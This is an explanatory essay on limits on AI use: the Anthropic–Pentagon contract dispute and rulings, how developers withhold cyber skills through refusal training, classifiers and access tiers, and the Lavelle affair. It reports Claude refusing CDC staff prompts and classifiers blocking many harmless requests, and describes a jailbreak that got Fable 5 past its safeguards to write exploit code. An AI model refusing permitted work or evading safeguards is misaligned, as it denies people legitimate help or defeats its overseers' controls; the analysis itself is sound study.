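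**Refusals at the CDC.** In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's work. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the solution.

The episode is weak evidence about military use because Claude Gov has no safeguard that can intervene. It is still relevant because training also affects which requests a model refuses, and a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Deleting two prohibitions from a contract would not retrain the model, so a department worried about refusals would need to test for them whatever the contract allowed.

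Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

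Michael's description has some basis. A supplier that can grant exceptions to a prohibition becomes something like a release authority for the prohibited uses, whereas a fixed prohibition gives it no part in an operation. An officer who had to telephone a company during an attack would have good reason to object. But Anthropic's offer would have given the department more freedom than a prohibition without exceptions, and the offer did not apply to the many military uses the policy already allowed. The company also had no technical means of stopping an officer from going ahead without calling.

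An unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company had no objection.

### Two courts and two statutes

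Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, for example by secretly adding harmful functions to it. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malicious software on a USB drive to compromise classified military networks. Lin ruled that the law was aimed at covert attacks and could not cover a company that openly insisted on contract terms.

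She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth said that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael listed its hostility "through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The two prohibitions had been in force for about two years without causing distrust. She concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech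 and had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

The government had a reasonable answer on motive, which was that it acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" clause, although the company had campaigned for AI safety for years. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael wrote in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin saw this as evidence that he did not really believe Anthropic was a security threat. But the email also suggests that the department cared about the contract term as well as the criticism, since it was apparently ready to make a deal once the two sides agreed on the wording.

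Anthropic challenged its designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for the District of Columbia. In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

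At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the department could have a valid concern even if Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model. "The model is unpredictable," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for the majority.

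| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10 | 2018 supply chain act |
| Does the risk have to involve malice? | Yes | No |
| Refusals at the CDC | A problem with the commercial model, without sign of malice | Evidence that Claude might fail to cooperate |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
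| Chance to respond | Came too late | Prompt and fair |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. It resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 or her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but it held that under the 2018 act Claude could be a risk whatever its developer intended.

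Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought the 2018 act required the same malicious intent as section 3252, which would have made the designation unlawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* instead says she argued that Anthropic did meet the act's definition of a risk. This summary probably omits a "not" by mistake, because the argument it describes would have supported the majority.

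Both sides can find support in the wording of the 2018 act. It refers to tampering by "any person", whereas section 3252 refers to "an adversary", so the majority could reasonably think that a supplier need not be an enemy for the act to apply. But the 2018 definition begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, which supports Henderson's view that Congress had deliberate harm in mind. A model that refuses a prompt because of its ordinary training fits the majority's reading more easily than Henderson's.

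The judges also seem to have understood the questioned operation differently. Lin described an executive who asked about a use of Claude and took no further action. According to Steptoe's summary, the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. If this was the same incident, the difference matters because asking about a use does not restrict it. Michael's own memorandum described the questioned use as clearly permitted by the existing terms.

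The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their readings can differ without contradicting each other. Lin also considered measures that were not before the appeals court, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government admitted that it had no statutory authority for the ban on contractors. But the courts do conflict over why Hegseth made the designations. He signed both on the same day, and one court found that he was punishing speech while the other found that he was responding to a contract dispute.

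Neither ruling requires the department to buy Claude. The D.C. ruling lets the department keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, and Lin's ruling protects the company from the government-wide ban. In mid-October the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the 2018 designation broadly, according to Steptoe. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case before all its judges, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

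### Elected authority and the right to refuse

The government's main principle is that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president and press Congress to change the law, but they have no such control over a company's chief executive. If each supplier could add its own rules, a commander might have to check each lawful operation against the terms of every program in use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a research group that supports Trump's policies. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier causes when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case.

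Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the D.C. case, told the judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. Anthropic could not impose new limits on a model already in service, but it could demand them as a condition of supplying the next one. By then the department might have built its work around Claude. This concern is legitimate and applies to any supplier that is hard to replace.

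The opposing principle is that nobody has to sell a product for a use they consider dangerous or wrong. A developer may also know more than its customers about how its model fails. Amodei said Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of how Claude behaved, and he accepted that private companies do not make military decisions. On his account, the company was deciding what it would sell, and the government could still buy something else.

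The two principles are compatible as long as either side can leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin affirmed that it was free to choose one. She and Lawfare both thought ordinary procurement powers were enough to end the relationship. The department replied that those powers might not keep Claude out of products sold by other contractors. Lin pointed to a rule against subcontracts with companies the government has formally barred, but that rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include the commercial version of Claude. The department's concern therefore had some basis, although Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it.

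Anthropic would have lost this freedom to refuse the work if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act as he threatened. Broad penalties can have a similar effect if a company must choose between accepting a clause and losing customers who have nothing to do with the disputed use. The right to refuse also has limits, because a supplier that withdraws from a running operation does much more harm than one that states its conditions before signing. Anthropic had disclosed its two prohibitions from the start, and it could not withdraw a deployed model.

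### What "lawful" leaves to the government

An "any lawful use" clause permits only legal operations. In the simple model, the set of permitted operations *A* contained those that both the law and the usage policy allowed under the 2025 terms. Under the new clause, it would contain everything the law allowed. The two prohibitions therefore made a difference only where surveillance or autonomous warfare would have been legal. An official who says that the department does not want to do these things, and that the law already forbids them, has not explained what the department would lose by promising not to do them.

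The best answer is that disputes about the wording could cause problems. "Mass surveillance" might mean only a program that examines millions of Americans, or it might include a search through a large foreign database that happens to contain some of their messages. An officer bound by the usage policy would have to consider how Anthropic might read the phrase, but under the new clause the officer could ask the department's own lawyers.

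Those lawyers would then be the first to decide what the developer had agreed to. A developer that cannot see how its customer uses the model is unlikely to notice a doubtful interpretation, let alone challenge it. Courts, Congress and government inspectors can still enforce the law, but they often learn of a secret programme late or not at all. American arms export law leaves the government similar room for interpretation because it does not define "legitimate self-defence".

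The executive can also change some of the rules that determine what is lawful. Directive 3000.09, for example, is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite. If a contract allows whatever the law and current policy allow, the customer can widen its permission by changing the policy, without asking the supplier. A contract could avoid this by naming the rules in force when it is signed, or by stating the prohibited use directly, as Anthropic wanted.

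Technology may make surveillance law far more permissive in practice even if the law stays the same. Suppose an agency lawfully holds files on a million people, and an analyst needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work, so the agency would have to concentrate on the people it had most reason to suspect. A language model that could read all the files in a few days would remove this obstacle. *F* would grow while *A* stayed the same, and many permitted operations would become possible for the first time.

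This is a strong argument for revising surveillance law. It is a weaker argument for having a supplier fill the gap, because a company's terms cover only its own model and the company's leaders can change them. But Congress may take years to act, and a contractual prohibition might prevent some of the harm until then.

### Other developers

Hegseth's January instruction applies to every developer that sells AI services to the department. He told Anthropic that the other developers had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He broke with Anthropic on 27 February. The same day, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement to provide AI to the department.

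In an internal memo that day, later leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", and called much of what they had said about it lies. OpenAI was a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his account needs independent support.

A safety layer could in principle restrain a customer better than a usage policy, because software can block a request that a contract merely prohibits. The layer works like a technical lock if the developer runs it and can see when it blocks something, but it does not restrain a department that runs it and can ignore the results. Claude Gov's monitor was closer to the second case, because Anthropic could not read its risk scores and the monitor had no power to intervene. Amodei's own limit therefore had no technical enforcement either, although it had a clear prohibition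 that a court could have interpreted.

Competition also reduces what one developer's refusal can achieve. If the department can choose among four comparable models, and each developer independently has an even chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four refuse is about 6 percent (0.5⁴). If at least one agrees, the department loses only the difference in quality between its first choice and the best model still available. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which suggests that the difference is small for some purposes.

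Developers could make refusal more effective by adopting the same prohibitions, but each would give up business that a rival might take. Some of their employees wanted stronger limits or at least an open debate. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. case in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Unless the full court reverses the D.C. ruling, a developer that rejects a clause the department considers essential may also lose its place in products that other contractors sell to the department.

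## How do developers withhold a capability that their model has?

Most customers send requests to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and never hold the model themselves. The developer can therefore check each request before the model answers it. The Pentagon, by contrast, used Claude Gov on systems closed to Anthropic.

Developers have gone furthest with such checks in computer security. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and the two groups often ask the same questions. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld some models' cyber skills from most customers.

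### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. About three weeks later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

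AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, Mythos Preview would lead by at least this much about 18 percent of the time by chance, even if the two models were equally good. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concluded from harder tests that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system.

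The imitation network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The tests do show that both models could take over a small, weakly defended network once they had access to it, so taking over such a network belongs in *F*, the set of things a user could do if no rule or lock prevented it.

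### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model to decline certain kinds of request. The refusals become part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so they apply wherever the model runs. A customer who runs a copy of the model cannot turn the refusals off without retraining it. People who download an openly published model can retrain it and remove them.

Refusal training is imprecise because the model usually has only the conversation as evidence. If a user asks for help with a flaw in a payroll system, the model cannot check whether the user maintains the system or wants to steal from it.

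Training can also keep a capability weak. When Anthropic trained its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, it limited their gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic therefore cannot give a trusted customer stronger versions of these skills by changing a setting. A model that only refuses requests still has the skill, so its developer can offer that skill to some users and not to others.

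### Checking requests and answers

A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens the main model's incoming requests and its answers, and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but obstructs more honest users.

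Suppose that users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter on a lenient setting might block 90 of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the others, or about 10,000 harmless ones. A strict setting might block 98 harmful requests and 4 percent of the others, or about 40,000. The strict setting therefore stops eight more harmful requests but also blocks about 30,000 more harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but developers do face this trade-off. The strict setting is the better choice if one of those eight requests would have shut down a hospital, but not if all eight would only have caused a nuisance.

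Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5, the public model it released in June 2026, from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. In a separate exercise, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden tasks, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks no developer can rule out such techniques and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

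A classifier is separate from the model, so a model delivered without one has only its trained refusals. A customer that operates the classifier can change or remove it.

### Accounts, tiers and contracts

Account and identity checks limit who can use a model rather than what they can ask it to do. OpenAI added identity and account security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in computer security, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that customers can use the riskiest tools only from approved network addresses. This makes a stolen password less useful. A developer can also close a suspicious account immediately, much as SpaceX disconnected unregistered Starlink terminals.

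An access tier combines a check on the user with a particular set of safeguards. A developer might help a bank's security team with exploits but refuse the same help to an anonymous subscriber. Tiers prevent some requests from being wrongly blocked, because the developer no longer has to infer a user's purpose from a few sentences. But the developer has to vet applicants, and an approved organisation may still have a dishonest employee.

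The usage policy restricts purposes that software has trouble recognising. A developer can suspend a customer who breaks the policy, provided that it finds out. When the model runs on the customer's own systems, the contract still binds the customer, but the other layers change:

| Layer | What it restricts | Who can lift it | On the customer's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Kinds of request | Anyone able to retrain the weights | Remains unless the customer can retrain |
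| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Whoever runs them | Depends on the customer |
| Identity checks | Users | Whoever runs the accounts | The customer decides who logs in |
| Access tier | Combinations of user and use | The developer, sometimes with government approval | The developer can refuse a new version but cannot easily change the old one |
| Usage policy | Purposes | The developer, by agreement | Remains, but the developer may not see a breach |

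When a customer rents a model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the weights stay with the cloud company, and the developer can arrange for its classifiers to run beside them. The customer is therefore not running the model "on its own systems" in this sense.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said this was the first model it had directly trained to find software flaws, and the first it had classified as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treated the model as "High" as a precaution, which required stronger safeguards but did not prevent its release.

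Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview in April. It gave selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme instead of selling the model to the public. Anthropic wanted these defenders to have a head start in securing software that billions of people use. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

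On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its classifiers sent requests on cybersecurity, and most requests on biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and had the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a tier for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

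A blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so they lose only the difference in value between its help and Fable's. That difference is small for a routine bug but may be large for a flaw that only Fable can find.

OpenAI arrived at a similar arrangement. In September it placed GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, at "Critical", the level above "High". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it had trained to stay within the scope a researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first. They were in Daybreak Red, a tier for people who test systems by attacking them, while Daybreak Blue is for other defenders.

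A model's name is a poor guide to what it could do without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports results from a test in which models try to rediscover 1,829 known software flaws. Mythos 5.1, released to vetted organisations at the beginning of September, found 78.3 percent. Opus 5.5, which went on general sale three weeks later, found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. On this test, the model Anthropic sold to the public had more of the restricted skill than the one it reserved for defenders. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 therefore matter as much as the decision about who may use Mythos.

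### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them in June. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States. According to RANE (2026), the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

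The government had restricted who could use the service, but the only available control shut it off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let developers apply a future ban only to the people it covers, but people would have to provide identity documents to use a general-purpose tool.

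The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious this was. RANE says the technique reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that it made the White House worry about China's access to the model. Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

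If Anthropic is right, the researchers reached only the safety margin, not the dangerous help it protects. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so others could repeat the test. A cautious official could still have reasoned that one gap made a second more likely, and that three days after the release nobody knew how serious the gaps were.

On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The more dangerous version returned first because its users were few and known. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary,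 said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

### Governments and companies as gatekeepers

For these releases, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models and safeguards. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself but said in June that it would extend access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. The export controls then gave the government a veto for two weeks. In August, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic was still adding Glasswing members alongside government partners, preferring organisations that protected critical infrastructure and had strict security controls.

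The companies still made most of the choices. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access made AI companies a new centre of power, because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Several of the first Glasswing partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them beat smaller competitors as well as protect their customers. Publishing the conditions for access and allowing appeals would reduce this problem, but impostors would then know what to fake.

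Anthropic moved towards open applications in the autumn. Security teams can now apply for Mythos through the company's Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a similar programme, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). From August, enterprise customers could also have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't give the model whatever task they like.

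### Costs to honest users

Classifiers blocked relatively little in their early years, because they covered few subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025 by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, described a system aimed mainly at questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The system increased the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. A year later, its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. The new system screened all traffic with a classifier that needed little computation and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. This used a fortieth of the computation needed to run the more demanding classifier on every exchange.

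Fable 5's classifiers had a much broader scope, and they intervened in just under 5 percent of sessions. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.05 percent of requests, because a session can contain many requests, and it includes justified blocks. But attackers are rare, so most of the affected users were probably honest. If one session in a thousand came from an attacker and the classifiers intervened in fifty, at least 49 of those fifty would have come from other users.

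The average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks affect users. A biologist or a security engineer might be blocked every day, while a novelist might never be. The classifier that Anthropic added to end the export controls made this problem worse by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding.

Anthropic then reduced the number of blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, intervened in 85 percent fewer medical and biology questions. Early tests of Fable 5.2 in November showed a further fall of about 40 percent in biology and 60 percent in cybersecurity. If the two biology figures measure the same thing, about nine blocks remained for every hundred in June (0.15 × 0.6). Anthropic says the safeguards stayed as strong as before, which would mean that many of the June blocks prevented no harm.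 The company had said at the time that it was accepting overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

Enforcing these limits also reduces customers' privacy. Some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, so Anthropic requires customers to let it keep 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models. Businesses that had been promised no retention objected in principle to such terms because their prompts may contain trade secrets. In November Anthropic was testing a system that leaves the records in the customer's infrastructure and monitors them there automatically. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were among the first users.

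Defenders outside the chosen group also lost time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but enterprise customers could not use a model of that class to scan their code until August, and other security teams could not apply for direct access until the autumn. The work a restricted model could have done in those months may have been valuable. OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. An attacker with the same access would have paid the same low price of roughly $1,300 an issue.

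### The open-model objection

A safeguard on Claude does not stop an attacker who uses another model. Open-weight models are the hardest to control, because anyone can download the weights, retrain the model not to refuse, and run it without an account or a classifier. If such models soon match the restricted ones, the restrictions may hinder defenders more than attackers. Some security researchers complained that Daybreak Blue's limits left them at a disadvantage to attackers.

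Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open among the leading ones, trailed American models by an average of seven months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the lag of open models at four to eight months. All three estimates concern general ability and predate Mythos Preview, so the gap in cyber skills could be wider or narrower.

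In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. On that trend, a model three months behind the leader could handle tasks about 64 percent as long (2^(−3/4.7)), and a model eight months behind about 31 percent. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether this was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

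Supporters of restricted release accept that others will catch up, but argue that defenders can use the delay to repair flaws. The software developer Willison (2026) took this view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If attackers had received the model on the same day as defenders, they could have searched for the same flaws before anyone repaired them.

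The value of the delay depends on how fast people repair software. If a fix exists on the first day and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every two months, 35 percent of the machines would still be vulnerable after three months, but only 6 percent after eight. In practice, many fixes arrive later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the models find flaws so quickly that verifying, disclosing and patching them now holds defenders up. A longer delay helps little if maintainers spend it working through a growing backlog of flaws.

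A competitor can also end the delay early. GPT-5.5 came close to matching the first tested version of Mythos Preview within about three weeks. Attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, but Anthropic's caution could then keep the capability from them only if those safeguards held. Refusing the Pentagon's contract terms also had limited effect while rivals accepted them.

Developers can lengthen the delay by making their models harder to copy. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, and the copy need not have any safeguards. Anthropic says techniques it now uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. The company has not shown how much this slowed any rival, and rivals could also improve through their own research.

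The objection is most convincing when the blocked help is already freely available. Anthropic has proposed grading a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to what a user could do with existing tools, including weaker models, and developers could use the same test to decide what to block. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open models, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration code. Blocking that behaviour in Fable 5 gave very little protection against a capable attacker and interrupted ordinary programmers, but it helped persuade the government to lift the export controls.

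## What happens when a limit is broken?

Locks and safeguards prevent some forbidden operations, but most limits also depend on somebody noticing a breach and responding to it. The most important things about a breach are whether the rule was clear, who noticed the breach, what followed, and whether the limit held afterwards.

### How General Lavelle read his orders

In the summer of 1971 General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force, which controlled American air force units in South Vietnam and Thailand. His crews could attack North Vietnam's air defences only in "protective reaction". Under the rule quoted in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026), fighters south of 20 degrees north could strike a missile or gun site that fired at American aircraft or was "activated against" them.

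At first, "activated" meant in practice that a missile site's radar was tracking an aircraft. The radar had to do this before the crew fired, and a receiver in the cockpit sounded a tone when it locked on. In late 1971 North Vietnam linked its missile sites to other radars, which tracked the aircraft and passed on its position. The missile crew could then leave its own radar off until launch, so pilots got little or no warning. Lavelle's superior, General Creighton Abrams, believed this tactic had brought down two American aircraft in December. Lavelle concluded that the whole network was now activated against every aircraft that entered North Vietnam, and that his aircrews could therefore always attack.

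His argument had some merit, because the old wording assumed a warning that pilots no longer received. But under his interpretation every flight met the condition, so it no longer restricted anyone. Lavelle did keep some limits, such as refusing to bomb 60 tanks because they were not air defences. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle* (2006), some strikes hit trucks or supply areas, which official reports described as missile or gun sites. Lavelle admitted that some of his interpretations were "probably beyond the literal intention of the rules".

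Lavelle said that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had told him to interpret the rules liberally instead of asking Washington to change them, and Laird confirmed this in 2007. Lavelle also heard second-hand that General John Vogt, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff at a conference in Honolulu, had called for more aggressive use of the existing rules. But Vogt later said he had told the conference that the enemy still had to fire first.

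The Joint Chiefs sent a less ambiguous message after Lavelle bombed a radar at Moc Chau in January 1972 that had been guiding North Vietnamese fighters. They told Abrams that they understood the reasons for the raid, but that it had broken the rules and he should not allow another.

### The sergeant's letter

On 23 January Lavelle sent aircraft to bomb the runway at Dong Hoi, so that North Vietnamese fighters could not use it to attack B-52s. The crews reported success and no enemy reaction. Lavelle, who was in the command post, said that they could not report "no reaction". He later explained that he had wanted them to report hostile radar, but his staff passed the instruction on as an order to report enemy fire. The standard form listed only missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and fighters as types of reaction, so it had no option for radar.

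Two days later Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn air base in Thailand, interviewed an aircrew who had met no enemy fire but had orders to report some. His supervisor told him to make up the details, so he wrote that guns had fired 10 to 15 rounds. Franks felt unable to complain to the inspector general of his wing, who was also its deputy commander and sometimes listened to these interviews. Instead, he wrote to Harold Hughes, a senator from his home state of Iowa. The letter reached the Air Force chief of staff, General John Ryan, on 8 March, and the Air Force's inspector general left for Saigon the next day.

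The inspector general found 28 unauthorised missions, totalling 147 sorties. Clodfelter (2016), in *Violating Reality*, compares these with the 25,000 to 40,000 sorties the Seventh Air Force flew in the same four months. The disputed sorties were at most 0.6 percent of the total, and the official records made them look legitimate. An outside inspector would have had little chance of finding them without a tip.

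Udorn also sent Lavelle's headquarters accurate accounts of the raids, so his superiors did not depend on the false records. From early February, according to Clodfelter, summaries based on these accounts went up the chain of command to Laird and President Richard Nixon, and no complaint came back.

Ryan recalled Lavelle on 23 March and offered him retirement or another post at a lower rank. Ryan had considered a court-martial but thought the loss of command was punishment enough. Lavelle retired, and the Pentagon said it was for health reasons until May, when Congress and the press forced it to admit that Ryan had dismissed him. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to keep him on the retired list as a major general, two ranks below his former one.

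Three of the officers who had carried out Lavelle's instructions later became four-star generals, and one of them, Charles Gabriel, became Air Force chief of staff. Franks, however, became easy to identify after a newspaper report, and his work in the intelligence section became difficult. He asked for a transfer and ended up as a clerk typist. His treatment gave others a reason not to report breaches, even though the Air Force leadership had learned of the false reports only because someone came forward.

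### What the White House had wanted

White House tapes released three decades later complicated the case against Lavelle. The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* is a transcript of a meeting on 3 February 1972, in which Nixon told Ellsworth Bunker, his ambassador to South Vietnam, that protective reaction should now include preventive attacks on missile sites. Abrams was to keep calling the attacks protective reaction and leave them out of briefings. "Do it, but don't say it," Nixon said. He had widened the set of permitted operations, *A*, while publicly keeping the old rule.

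The tape does not clear Lavelle completely. He had ordered the first disputed strikes almost three months earlier. Nixon's permission covered missile sites and ran only until 17 February, when he left for China. The transcript also does not show that the message ever reached Lavelle. But about 70 percent of the disputed strikes took place after Washington began receiving the daily summaries, and two of them included Nixon-approved attacks on artillery.

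In June 1972 Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that Lavelle had received "a bad rap". He then told the press that Lavelle had exceeded his authority and that it was proper to relieve him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fight to vindicate general dies in the Senate* (2010), an Air Force board later concluded that the White House and the Pentagon had withheld evidence of Nixon's authorisation. Kissinger replied that Nixon had never issued formal orders for the bombing and that Lavelle had repeatedly violated existing orders.

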